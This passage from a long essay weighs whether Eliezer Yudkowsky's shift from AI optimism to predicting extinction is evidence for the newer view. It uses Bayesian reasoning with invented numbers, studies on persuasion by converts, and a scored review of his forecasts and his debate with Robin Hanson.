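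This reading doesn't easily explain why he was slow to change his plans. In 2001, by his own account, he dropped the assumption that AI couldn't be dangerous but kept his plan to start coding, much as he had kept his plan to rush towards AI after noticing the danger of nanotechnology. In his 2008 post about that year, he wrote that he should have stopped and rethought everything that rested on the assumption. Instead he repeated his old arguments against banning technologies.

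A defender can reply that people often need years to work out what follows from a new belief. That is fair for the decision to stop coding, which came about a year later. It doesn't explain the call for a ban, which came more than twenty years later and also depended on the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time. In 2010 Yudkowsky already believed that most superintelligences would be dangerous, and he concluded from this that people should work on Friendly AI.

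### The case for a constant pattern

The other reading is that only the technology has changed, and that Yudkowsky has always expected imminent extinction, thought one technology would decide everything, and belonged to a small group that could see it. Garfinkel gives the best evidence for this, calling Yudkowsky's fear of nanotechnology around 1999 "so analogous" to his current belief about AI. In both cases, Yudkowsky assigned an unusually high probability to near-term doom from an emerging technology.

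Yudkowsky was only about twenty, and Garfinkel admits that it might be unfair to bring up such an old forecast. But he thinks it is still informative, because Yudkowsky had thought hard about the subject, was already active among people who discussed it, and gave up the belief at some unknown date. For this reading, the resemblance matters more than the fact that the forecast failed.

The idea of a small group building AI also appears in several periods. In 2001 the institute promoted Flare, a programming language for building a seed AI, under the heading "Earth Needs Flare", and promised that it would solve problems no other language realistically could. Yudkowsky may or may not have written that text himself. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, he pictured a few programmers with some deep new insights working on an AI in a basement until it could reprogram itself.

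Nanotechnology, which he had feared as a weapon in human hands, remained part of his view as a tool for the AI. In the same debate he expected the AI to spend some years reaching a critical point, improve a hundredfold to a millionfold before it had nanotechnology, and then improve further.

But in 1999 Yudkowsky called nanotechnology "purely material (and thus, amoral)" and feared that people would deliberately misuse it, whereas his argument about AI needs no malicious person, because the machine's own goals are the danger. An error about how soon people would build nanotechnological weapons, or how they would use them, therefore doesn't reveal a faulty step in the argument about AI. The small group has also become less important, since Yudkowsky now wants most of the world's governments to act, and Garfinkel points out that many other experts are very concerned about AI.

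Two cases are also weak evidence of a pattern, and someone who warned about two real dangers would fit this one too. The pattern is better evidence about Yudkowsky's temperament than about AI. He may have a lasting tendency to expect catastrophe soon and also have reversed his view of a superintelligence's goals. The pattern can't explain the change by itself, because he had expected AI to be the rescue from nanotechnology and had to stop believing it would be good before he could see it as the new threat.

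### Gebru and Torres on a shared ideology

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Torres argue more broadly that Yudkowsky's values have stayed the same. They group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres describes the movements' shared vision as abundance, immortality and trillions of "post-human" people spread among the stars, with superintelligence as the most direct way there. Accelerationists such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen think AI will probably deliver this future, while "doomers" such as Yudkowsky think AI will probably kill everyone first.

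Gebru and Torres call the utopia and the apocalypse "two sides of the same coin", according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper. They trace the project to twentieth-century eugenics through the early transhumanists. They also argue that talk of existential risk lets companies present themselves as safety organisations while escaping responsibility for harm their products already do.

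If they are right, Yudkowsky changed sides in an argument within one ideology. Torres extends this argument in the 2025 review by distinguishing "terminal extinction", in which our species dies out, from "final extinction", in which it dies out and leaves no posthuman descendants. Torres says that Yudkowsky and Soares care only about preventing final extinction.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, answers that people can share the assumptions behind a debate without sharing an ideology. A medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in voting and in the right to criticise those in charge. That would help the peasant understand American politics, but it wouldn't make the two parties the same. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks people who delay it are responsible for deaths. Brennan adds that many people worry about advanced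 AI without accepting transhumanism.

Torres's quotations show that Yudkowsky would accept an end to our species under some conditions, but not that he is indifferent to it, since a person can accept an outcome and still think it terrible. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he imagined a good superintelligence setting up a world with better rules and then fading into the background, partly because people are happier when they run their own lives.

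Torres's own position is the best reason to judge Yudkowsky's forecast separately from his ideology. Torres rejects transhumanism and wants a permanent ban, yet agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that a superintelligence nobody could control would probably annihilate everyone by default. The critique of their ideology is more useful to readers deciding whether to join the campaign, because anyone who wants superintelligence never to be built should know that Yudkowsky and Soares want to build it later. Konstantinou, who also dislikes transhumanism but takes the warning seriously, thinks the book plays down their transhumanism to build a wider coalition.

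### What "conversion" implies

A writer who accepts the first reading can call the change a conversion, but should say which belief changed and when. Around 2001 or 2002, Yudkowsky stopped believing that a superintelligence would be good no matter who built it. The sentence "A former AI enthusiast now wants a ban" combines that change with a change of strategy two decades later, and may leave readers thinking that he gave up transhumanism.

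On the second reading, "conversion" is misleading unless the writer adds that Yudkowsky had already expected a catastrophe for years, from nanotechnology. Otherwise the word suggests that he had previously expected none. And if Gebru and Torres are right, it would be wrong to describe him as having abandoned the worldview of the people building AI. He still shares much of their hope for the future, but he disagrees with them about whether anyone would survive to see it.

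## Whether a reversal is evidence for the newer view

Yudkowsky once expected superintelligence to be good and now expects it to kill everyone. A reader who knew nothing else about the subject should raise their estimate of the risk on learning this, but probably by only a few percentage points.

### What the change takes away and what it adds

Suppose a reader's credence in extinction from superintelligence built with present methods is 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. (All the numbers here are invented.) Suppose also that 30 per cent of thinkers like the young Yudkowsky would come to expect extinction if the claim were true, and 20 per cent would if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5, so the reader's odds become 1.5 to 4, a credence of about 27 per cent.

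Suppose instead that the thinker is prone to dramatic views. Such people often leave one dramatic view for another, so perhaps 33 per cent of them would change their minds if the claim were true and 30 per cent if it were false. The ratio falls to 1.1, and the reader ends up about 22 per cent confident in the claim. Yudkowsky feared extinction from nanotechnology before he feared it from AI, so a critic has some grounds for choosing the lower figure.

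A thinker who reverses position also withdraws their old testimony and adds new testimony. Suppose a reader divided their odds of extinction by 1.2 because of Yudkowsky's early optimism. When he gives up that optimism, they should multiply by 1.2 to undo this. If his new opinion justifies multiplying by a further 1.25, the whole change multiplies their odds by 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5, as in the first example.

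Someone who never heard the early optimism has nothing to undo, so they should multiply their odds by only 1.25, which takes them from 20 per cent to about 24. Most people who read about Yudkowsky today are in this position, because they learn about the old view and the new one at the same time. They can easily overreact by correcting for an influence he never had on them.

We can also compare the convert with an equally well-informed person who has always believed in the danger. Suppose that when this believer looks at the evidence again, they have a 90 per cent chance of keeping their belief if it is true and an 80 per cent chance if it is false. Keeping it then favours the danger by a ratio of only 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, because people usually keep their beliefs either way. But the believer's first opinion counts too. If it favoured the danger by a ratio of 1.2, the believer's whole record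 favours it by 1.2 × 1.125 = 1.35. The convert's change of mind favours the danger by 1.5, but their first opinion pointed the other way, so their whole record favours it by 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25. With these numbers, the convert's change is stronger evidence than the believer's persistence, but the believer's whole record is slightly stronger evidence than the convert's.

If the first opinions were worthless, the order reverses, with 1.5 for the convert and 1.125 for the believer. A defender of the newer view might therefore want to dismiss what Yudkowsky wrote at seventeen as a teenager's enthusiasm, but 1.5 may then be too high. Teenagers give up enthusiasms for many reasons, so a change from such a view is less surprising whether or not the new view is true.

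### Reasons to give a convert extra weight

Changing sides gives a thinker close knowledge of the argument he gave up, which may not be the one his opponents now make. Yudkowsky once made the case for hurrying to build AI, and few of his present opponents have thought about it for as long. But his case relied on objective value, and most people who are hopeful about AI today argue something else, for example that developers can train systems to behave well and correct their mistakes as the systems improve. Recognizing the flaw in the first argument doesn't qualify anyone to reject the second. A researcher who has spent ten years training neural networks may know more about that dispute than Yudkowsky does, without ever having changed sides.

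Converts also lose some pride and have to abandon plans. In his account on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky calls his younger self a fool and asks how he could have missed something so obvious "for six damned years". He had to give up a plan to write the AI himself. Such losses make people less likely to change their minds whether the new view is true or false. They make a change of mind better evidence for the new view only if they deter people with weak reasons more than people with strong ones.

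Suppose that, without pride to discourage them, 40 per cent of people would change sides if the claim were true and 32 per cent if it were false, a ratio of 1.25. If pride stops a quarter of the first group and three-eighths of the second, 30 and 20 per cent still change sides, and the ratio rises to 1.5. If pride stops half of each group, the ratio stays at 1.25, so the fact that someone overcame pride to change sides adds no further evidence for the claim.

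Publicly admitting a mistake may also harm a person's reputation less than people think. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, asked 281 published scientists to imagine that another laboratory had failed to reproduce a finding, either their own or someone else's. The original scientist then either conceded in public or insisted that the effect was real. On a five-point scale where a higher score means a worse reputation, scientists judging someone else gave an average of 2.09 after a concession and 2.38 after a refusal. Those who imagined that the finding was their own expected about 2.9 either way.

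Onlookers were kinder than the scientists expected, and kindest to those who conceded. But only the harm a person expects when deciding whether to concede matters as evidence, because that is what might stop them. The scientists didn't expect conceding to harm them more than holding out would, but they were imagining the loss of a single finding, which is much smaller than the loss of a plan for the future of the world. Yudkowsky remembers expecting to lose status, but he confessed publicly about six years after he changed his mind, on a blog about overcoming bias, whose readers were likely to admire the confession.

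The third reason, that converts speak against their earlier interest, applies only weakly to Yudkowsky. A person with an institute and a donor committed to building AI has a motive to keep believing that the AI will be good, so it is stronger evidence when they stop. But Yudkowsky kept the institute, the donor and the subject. If AI is dangerous by default, an institute that studies how to make it safe is more important than before, so the new belief served him about as well as the old one. Someone who leaves an AI company and gives up valuable shares is a much clearer case.

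Yudkowsky's later career offers a better example. Around 2020, he and his colleagues lost faith in their own research. This was awkward to admit to their donors, so the admission is good evidence that alignment is hard to solve by their methods. It wasn't a reversal, though, because they already thought the problem was hard.

### Reasons to give a convert less

Yudkowsky's early judgement was confident and, by his own later account, wrong. A reader may wonder whether he will one day find an equally bad step in his present argument.

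Yudkowsky's defenders can answer that he was very young and found the mistake himself, but Garfinkel's criticism concerns a later period. In a list of changes he would make to *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel says it would have been unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s to be very confident of a fast take-off, meaning a rapid rise from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. He says the arguments for one had significant gaps, and the people making them had not yet dealt with many possible arguments for a slow take-off. He isn't claiming that there is now an expert consensus against fast take-offs. If he is right about the gaps, Yudkowsky was still too confident in a fast take-off after correcting his mistake about goals.

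However, a poor record normally moves the likelihood ratio towards 1 but not below it, so the thinker's opinion becomes weaker evidence for a view without becoming evidence against it. A high reading on a thermometer that is often wrong is weak evidence of heat, but it isn't evidence of frost. Yudkowsky's warning would be evidence of safety only if he were wrong more often than chance on questions like this, and a single reversal can't establish that.

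New commitments also bring new rewards. Yudkowsky now has a bestselling book, a following and a reputation as the man who saw the danger early, and he would lose much of this if he changed his mind again. Nearly all of it came long after 2002, when very few people wanted to hear that AI might kill them, so it can't explain why he adopted the view. But it does give him a motive to keep the view, which makes his holding it for more than twenty years weaker evidence than it would be from someone with nothing to lose.

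The most serious problem is that converts attract attention that people who reconsider and keep their views do not. Campaigners look for converts because converts make good speakers. Lyons, Hasell and colleagues, in *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, give examples of people who publicly changed sides on vaccines, climate change and nuclear power.

Suppose 100 independent optimists look at the evidence again and, using the same invented figures as before, each has a 30 per cent chance of converting if the danger is real and a 20 per cent chance if it is not. A newspaper wants to interview one convert. The chance that there is at least one is 1 − 0.7¹⁰⁰ if the danger is real and 1 − 0.8¹⁰⁰ if it is not. Both are very close to 1, so finding a convert to interview is almost no evidence either way. If the newspaper had counted all 100 and found that 30 had converted, the likelihood ratio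 would be about 17 in favour of the danger being real.

This criticism applies most strongly to a reader who went looking for a convert or was sent to one by a campaigner. It would not apply to someone who read Yudkowsky on the extropians list in 1996 and happened to keep following him. Most readers today are closer to the first case, since they have heard of him largely because of what he did after he changed his mind.

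### Counting changes in both directions

The remedy is to choose a group before looking at how its members' opinions changed. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun are a convenient group because they shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's best-known prize, for their work on neural networks, not for their opinions about risk. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had thought machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. Bengio also became much more worried that year, after seeing what ChatGPT could do. LeCun has remained unconvinced that AI threatens human survival. So two of the three became more worried, and none became less worried.

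Three people is a very small group, and Hinton and Bengio know each other's work too well to count as independent evidence. They also changed their minds about a different question, mainly coming to think that superintelligence might arrive much sooner than they had expected. Neither had argued, as Yudkowsky had, that it would be good whoever built it. Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, far below Yudkowsky's near-certainty. Their changes of mind support taking the danger seriously more than they support the claim in the title of Yudkowsky's book.

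Some people have moved the other way. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher known for theorems about why machines with many different goals might seek power, argued in 2024 that many of the usual arguments for expecting extinction from AI were wrong. Garfinkel reports that a number of people became much more sympathetic to slow take-offs after others published arguments for them. This change concerns one premise, and someone can expect a slow take-off and still be very worried. But the change weakens the claim that people will get no useful practice before the attempt that matters.

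Sam Altman may be another case. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. His 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* is mostly about the benefits, but he still discussed alignment, so he may have changed his emphasis without changing his estimate of the risk. He also ran a company that was trying to build the technology, and a change of mind that serves one's interests deserves less weight than one that goes against them.

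Nobody has a complete list of such changes, and even a complete list could mislead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 researchers start out unworried and 100 start out worried, and that 5 per cent of each group switch. Then 50 people become worried and 5 stop worrying. There would be ten times as many conversions to worry, although both groups were equally likely to switch. The rates are the useful figures, and to calculate them we would need to know how many people on each side reconsidered without changing their minds.

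### When the reasons make the story unnecessary

Yudkowsky has published his reasons for changing his mind, so readers no longer have to treat the change as testimony alone. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, on Read the Sequences, he explains how to weigh testimony once the reasons behind it are known. He imagines a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. If we hear only the claims, we should believe the geologist and doubt the boy. If both then give equally good technical arguments, with references that check out, the geologist has at most a minor advantage.

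He illustrates the mathematics with a garden sprinkler that runs for 10 per cent of the night. While it is running, there is a 90 per cent chance that the pavement is slippery. A person who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 per cent. If they can see the sprinkler running, they should put it at 90 per cent, and being told that it is night does not change that. Night makes the pavement slippery only through the sprinkler, so seeing the sprinkler running screens off the night.

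In the same way, if a claim is true there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts who meet those arguments tend to believe it. The truth affects what experts believe only by way of the arguments and evidence, at least in theory. For a reader who already knows the arguments:

P(truth given argument and expert belief) = P(truth given argument)

The argument behind Yudkowsky's change was that an optimization process can steer the future towards any outcome it scores highly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that understanding this argument raises a reader's confidence in the newer view from 20 per cent to 40 per cent, or odds of 2 to 3. If the reader then multiplies those odds by 1.5 because the same argument changed Yudkowsky's mind, they reach 50 per cent but count the argument twice. Multiplying by 1.05 would be more reasonable and would leave them at about 41 per cent.

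The ratio doesn't have to be exactly 1 because, as Yudkowsky says, we can never completely stop relying on authority. A good authority is more likely to know about any evidence on the other side. Judging a step in an argument can also take intuition that comes only from decades of experience. And the reader has to be able to follow the argument, since otherwise the details are just "impressive noises". Someone who can't judge the argument about optimization processes still has to rely on testimony, so the larger ratios remain appropriate for them.

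Yudkowsky's conversion now adds very little to the argument for his newer view. A defender might say it counts as evidence because he badly wanted a superintelligence to be good, so he had every motive to find a flaw in the argument and failed to find one. That was worth knowing in 2002, but since then a great many hostile readers have had the same motive and more than twenty years to look.

### Changes caused by argument and by data

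By his own account, Yudkowsky changed his mind because of an idea, not new data, and this affects how much his change is worth.

When new data changes someone's mind, they may have seen something the rest of us have not. Suppose an engineer at an AI company becomes frightened after testing an unreleased model. Her fear is evidence about that model, and it remains evidence after we have heard her reasoning, because we can't run the tests ourselves. If she published all her results, her change of mind would lose most of its evidential value, as Yudkowsky's has. The cases of Hinton and Bengio fall somewhere in between. Both men reacted largely to systems anyone could use, but they knew far better than most people what was surprising about those systems.

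An argument differs from new information because it was available all along. A perfect reasoner would already have worked out everything that followed from what they knew, so only new information would change their mind. Real people haven't done this, so a new argument can rightly change their views a lot, but it also shows that they had missed something. If Yudkowsky could miss a simple point for six years while thinking about little else, he may be missing another one now, and so may his critics.

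Yudkowsky's change of mind is also limited as evidence because it was driven by an argument. His point about optimization processes would be correct even if the AI systems companies build turned out to be safe, so a clever person would be almost equally likely to discover it whether those systems were safe or dangerous. The change is therefore strong evidence that the old argument for safety was bad, but weak evidence about how dangerous real systems are. A reader who used to share the young Yudkowsky's faith in clever machines should give it up, while someone who never had it has much less reason to change their view.

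It therefore matters which change we mean. The idea he had in 2002 removed a reason for confidence. His later pessimism rests partly on how companies train neural networks and on his own institute's failures, and a reader can check most of these facts without knowing that he was ever an optimist.

### How audiences treat converts

Experiments on persuasion measure how much converts sway people, not whether a change of mind is evidence for the newer view, so their results are useful mainly as a warning about our own reactions.

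In 1966 Walster, Aronson and Abrahams compared how persuasive a criminal and a prosecutor were when each argued that the law should have more power or less. As Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human* describes it, the criminal was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement. People sensibly gave more weight to a speaker who had nothing to gain. But the criminal was arguing against his current interest in weaker courts, whereas a convert may only be arguing against an interest he used to have. The experiment is therefore a better guide to how people would respond to an AI executive calling for regulation than to how they respond to Yudkowsky.

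Levine and Valle (1975), in *The convert as a credible communicator*, compared former alcoholics with a lifelong teetotaller, all arguing against alcohol and sometimes in identical words. In all four versions tested, people rated the former alcoholic and his message more favourably. The ratings were higher still when he spoke in the first person, and when his past drinking had been extreme rather than similar to the participants' own.

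Preferring the former alcoholic is partly reasonable, because he knows from experience what heavy drinking does. Yudkowsky was once enthusiastic about superintelligence, but he has no such experience of it, because nobody has lived with one yet. If audiences respond to extreme pasts in general, they will find him more persuasive because his early views were so extreme, even though those views make his judgement look worse.

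Lyons and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments in 2017, with 727 American adults. Each watched one of three clips from a talk by Mark Lynas, an environmental writer who had campaigned against genetically modified crops and later came to support them. In the first clip, he gave arguments for the crops, such as their lower need for insecticide. In the second, which was about as long, he also described his former beliefs and called them myths. The third was about twice as long and included his explanation that he had changed his mind when he realised he accepted the science on climate change but not on crops.

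Both conversion clips raised viewers' ratings of the arguments by about 0.28 points on a seven-point scale, but had no clear effect on how honest, trustworthy or expert Lynas seemed. Using the 597 viewers in their models, Lyons and colleagues estimated that the stronger-seeming arguments improved attitudes to the crops by 0.15, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. The total across all the paths in the model, including small ones in the opposite direction, was only about 0.08 for the short conversion clip and 0.13 for the long one.

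The explanation is less certain than it looks from the numbers. The researchers asked about attitudes before they asked about the arguments, so some people may have rated the arguments highly because they already agreed with them. It is also harder to tell what difference the conversion made because 54 per cent of the people who saw the plain clip said that Lynas had changed his mind, compared with just over 90 per cent in the other groups.

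In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Can a Critic Who Becomes a Believer Sway Others?*, Lyons credits the two-sided form of the message, which presents the old beliefs and then refutes them. That would be a good reason to find it more convincing, since answering objections strengthens an argument. But a lifelong supporter of the crops could have answered the same objections. None of the clips featured a lifelong supporter, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the answers rather than the conversion. The researchers also tested only a change from opposing a technology to supporting it, and Yudkowsky's went the other way.

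A conversion story can also improve people's opinions without changing what they are prepared to do. Conlin, Kumble and colleagues tested such stories in *Re-Routing Persuasion* on American adults who had not had a COVID-19 vaccine. Compared with one-sided messages, the conversion stories led to better attitudes to vaccination but did not directly reduce resistance to it. According to the University of Kansas' *Study shows narrative conversion messages boost attitudes about COVID vaccinations*, the researchers think participants saw their own doubts in the convert and then looked more closely at the arguments. If so, this is the best use of a conversion story, because people ought to change their minds by examining the arguments.

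Audiences don't always admire people who change their minds. Kreps and colleagues gave people scenarios in which politicians changed position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage after first taking either a moral or a practical stand. Kreps told the University of Utah that leaders who had taken a moral stand looked worse when they changed. Kellogg Insight's *Surprising Role of Surprise in Hypocrisy* reports that the more certain someone sounds when first stating a view, the more hypocritical they seem if they later contradict it. Yudkowsky's early position was moral and very certain, so some people will probably hold the change against him for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

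Fritz (2023) objects in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership* that such studies leave out details people normally use to tell a real change of mind from pandering. Yudkowsky has supplied many such details, including his reasons, his doubts about his own memory and the plans he gave up. These details are good evidence that he is sincere, but people can sincerely give up a true belief for a false one.

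Readers can test how much the story of a reversal influences them by imagining the same argument from someone who has believed its conclusion since childhood. If the argument then seems weaker, the story was part of what persuaded them.

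## How Yudkowsky's forecasts have turned out

Yudkowsky's early forecasts about technology nearly all failed. He has since won a public bet on how soon AI would excel at competition mathematics, and events have partly supported each side in his long argument with Robin Hanson about how AI would arrive. Nobody can yet judge his best-known forecast, that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone.

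### How to score a record

The fairest way to judge Yudkowsky's forecasts is to list all of them before checking how any turned out. Suppose a forecaster got 70 of 100 predictions right. A critic could publish six of the misses and an admirer six of the hits. Both lists would be accurate, but readers would learn little from either, because almost anyone who makes 100 predictions gets at least six right and six wrong.

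The best-known list of Yudkowsky's errors was compiled by a critic, Garfinkel, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*. Garfinkel calls his examples cherry-picked and expects that a full survey would give a better impression of Yudkowsky. He later explained that he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists some years earlier to learn the history of the field, and that he chose the cases that came to mind first when writing. He had wanted to show that a dramatic and overconfident belief guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career, but he dropped that claim when he realised that his sample was probably biased. He thinks one-sided selection is fair here because many people already respect Yudkowsky highly and Yudkowsky often draws attention to his own successes.

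If a forecaster gives probabilities, we can also score their confidence. A standard measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who says 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 every time. Over many forecasts, confident people score well only if they are usually right.

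Yudkowsky has seldom given such numbers for dated events. A commenter on Garfinkel's post quotes Yudkowsky as saying that naming particular years is "a cognitively harmful sort of activity", because he feared that any probabilities he put into words would be worse than his intuitions. He may be right about his own mind, but without numbers readers can't tell his 30 per cent guesses from his 90 per cent ones. For most of his forecasts, we can only check whether his best guess came true, how far off it was, and what other people were predicting at the time.

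The table gives his approximate age at each forecast, because a mistake at 20 is weaker evidence about his present judgement than one at 40. It covers only some of his forecasts and over-represents those that people have argued about.

| Forecast | Age | What he or his group predicted | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology, 1999 | 20 | "no later than 2010" | Failed |
| Nanotechnological war, 1999 | 20 | "before 2015" | Failed |
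| Seed AI surpassing people, 1999 | 20 | 2020 as the "most realistic estimate" | Failed |
| His team's AI, 2001 | 21 | 2005 to 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010" | Failed |
| Flare, 2001 | 21 | A language for problems no other could realistically solve | Failed |
| Debate with Hanson, from 2008 | 29 | A small team makes a sudden leap with little computing power | Wrong about computing power; the leap is still open |
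| Bet with Bryan Caplan, 2017 | 37 | AI ends the world before 2030 | Open |
| Mathematics gold medal, 2021–22 | 42 | Over 16 per cent by the end of 2025 | Happened in July 2025 |
| Extinction, 2025 | 46 | Everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods | Open |

### The forecasts of 1999 to 2001

When Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, he believed that its best-known advocate, the engineer Eric Drexler, was giving a ballpark figure of 2013. An older version of the passage, which a defender quotes under Garfinkel's post, gives Drexler's figure as 2015 and Yudkowsky's guess as 2010. Nobody has yet built general-purpose machines that assemble things atom by atom and copy themselves. Drexler was also wrong, so Yudkowsky was partly repeating an expert's mistake, but in both versions he chose an earlier date than Drexler's.

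Only the date has proved wrong, however. Yudkowsky also wrote of the "virtual certainty of deliberate misuse" once people had nanotechnology, and that remains untested because they don't have it. It isn't clear whether he meant that somebody would misuse it, which is easy to believe of any powerful tool, or that somebody would use it to kill everyone.

Yudkowsky warned that his 2001 forecast about his own team was "only a guess, and heavily contingent on funding levels". The latest date in its range has passed, and the institute never built the AI. The forecast was partly a plan, so he could make it fail by changing his mind, as he says he did in late 2002 when he decided he wasn't ready to write code. That partly excuses the missed date, but not his belief that an untested design would lead a small group to a superhuman mind within about a decade. A MIRI colleague who defends him on most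 other points calls that belief "very dumb".

One commenter argues that Yudkowsky's 2020 estimate was a good forecast, because AI that surpasses people now looks likely in the 2020s and almost everyone in 1999 would have put the chance near zero. The commenter supposes that Yudkowsky then saw about a 30 per cent chance of it happening in the 2020s, but Yudkowsky never stated such a figure, so nobody can score it. The comparison with other people is still reasonable, since a guess ten years too early is better than one fifty years too late.

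The programming language Flare deserves less weight than the other failures. Its documentation said "Flare is really good" and promised ideas that no programming language had ever contained, but people who promote new languages usually exaggerate. Nobody adopted it. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who had followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003, thought its premise ludicrous at the time and recalls that almost no effort went into it.

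Garfinkel also counts the theoretical work of these years against Yudkowsky, including the 2002 chapter on general intelligence, because nobody seems to have built anything important on it. Branwen replies that Yudkowsky never denied that other approaches could produce AI, but was looking for a provably safe one and expected the others to be extremely dangerous when they worked. This is a good answer to the charge that he thought only his own methods could succeed, but it doesn't explain why, in about 2005, he still thought a few brilliant people might be enough to build the AI.

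### The debate with Robin Hanson

Yudkowsky and Hanson began their debate in 2008 on the blog they shared. Yudkowsky's typical scenario was a small team in a basement whose program learns to reprogram itself. Hanson expected progress to come from many contributors who each improved part of the technology, using a great deal of hardware and accumulated knowledge, and thought no single group would get very far ahead of the rest.

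Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed greatly about scale. Hanson asked about a world economy that grew by a factor of 10^20 in a week. Yudkowsky answered that this didn't sound right, except perhaps at the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology. His own version allowed for some years of slower progress first.

Garfinkel picks out four of the reasons Yudkowsky gave for expecting a leap:

- A person's genetic information takes up less than a gigabyte.
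- The brain doesn't look very complicated beside a computer operating system.
- A small difference in brain design seems to separate people from chimpanzees, who can't do any science at all.
- Natural selection is a simple process, and it produced the human mind.

These are reasons to think that a short program could produce intelligence, but they don't show that it could run on a small computer. Garfinkel is willing to accept that ten million lines of code might be enough for a system that can learn to do whatever a given person can do, but points out that computing power could still be the main obstacle. Natural selection also had billions of years and a whole planet to work with, so it is a poor example of producing intelligence with few resources.

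Both sides have claimed that events proved them right. In 2017 Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without records of human games. Its design was fairly simple, and within days it was stronger than the version that had beaten one of the world's best players. Hanson replied that an unusually large advance in one game was weak evidence about AI as a whole. In late 2021 Yudkowsky still claimed that events had supported him more than Hanson.

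Branwen agrees with him, arguing that a few dozen lines of code can now describe a general design that takes over one field after another, whereas Hanson had favoured many small models, each made by specialists for one problem. But Branwen also lists enormous computing power among the things Yudkowsky foresaw, which is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI built in a basement. Another defender concedes that Yudkowsky underestimated how much computing AI would need and overestimated the importance of programs that rewrite themselves.

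Garfinkel thinks Hanson's side fits the evidence better, because computing power and data have been central to recent progress. But he admits that Hanson did badly in other ways. Hanson praised Cyc, a project in which people typed in common-sense facts by hand, and it now looks like a dead end. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects AI progress to be fairly smooth, thinks the world looks more like Hanson's predictions on how gradual progress would be and how widely it would spread, but that Hanson's predictions of when AI would arrive look bad.

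As of December 2026, the leading AI systems are general ones trained by large companies. Training them takes many researchers and so much expensive computing hardware that nobody could have done it in a basement.

AI has also begun to automate AI research, which Yudkowsky expected to set off the leap. So far this has happened gradually, inside large companies whose staff direct the work.

In the basement story, a program improves itself suddenly once it understands its own code. Gradual automation looks more like Hanson's account. But Yudkowsky always allowed for some years of ordinary progress before the critical point, so someone who still expects a leap can say that AI hasn't reached that point yet.

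| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much computing power? | Little | A great deal | Hanson |
| Who makes the advances? | One small team | Many contributors | Hanson |
| What kind of system? | A simple, general design | Many parts and much accumulated knowledge | Yudkowsky on the design, Hanson on the need for data |
| How does AI pass the human level? | In a sudden leap | Gradually | Hanson so far, but still open |

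Hanson comes out ahead in this comparison, though the last question, which matters most for the extinction argument, is still open. The result also depends on which questions the table includes. If it included how soon powerful general AI would come, Hanson would lose on that question.

### Neural networks, Go and GPT-4

Yudkowsky didn't expect neural networks to succeed as they have. In 2008 he mocked the argument that a neural network should become intelligent because it resembles the brain. He had a point, since resemblance alone doesn't make a machine work, but neural networks did work. The MIRI colleague says Yudkowsky should lose credit for this compared with Shane Legg and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, who both expected more from neural networks.

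He also underestimated how quickly AI would master Go. His fellow researcher Carl Shulman expected faster progress, and Yudkowsky was surprised when AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016.

Large language models surprised him again. In a conversation with Yudkowsky in late 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked whether the abilities of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released the year before, were evidence for Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky answered that they were some evidence for Amodei's view, which seemed close to Christiano's, because Amodei had made something like a prediction in advance. This is the right way to give credit, since almost anyone can make their theory fit a result they already know. In March 2023 Yudkowsky told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 was a bit smarter than he had thought the technology would get.

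His mistakes about timing go in both directions, so a reader can't correct his forecasts simply by adding ten years to them. Around 2000 he expected nanotechnology and superhuman AI much too soon, but he underestimated how quickly Go programs and language models would improve. The MIRI colleague suspects that in 2010 or 2014 Yudkowsky would have given later dates for advanced AI than most others who were worried about it.

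The later mistakes are more relevant to his present views because he made them as an adult, about the technology he now warns against. He misjudged what neural networks could do, although this doesn't directly test his beliefs about the goals such networks would have.

### The bets with Christiano and Caplan

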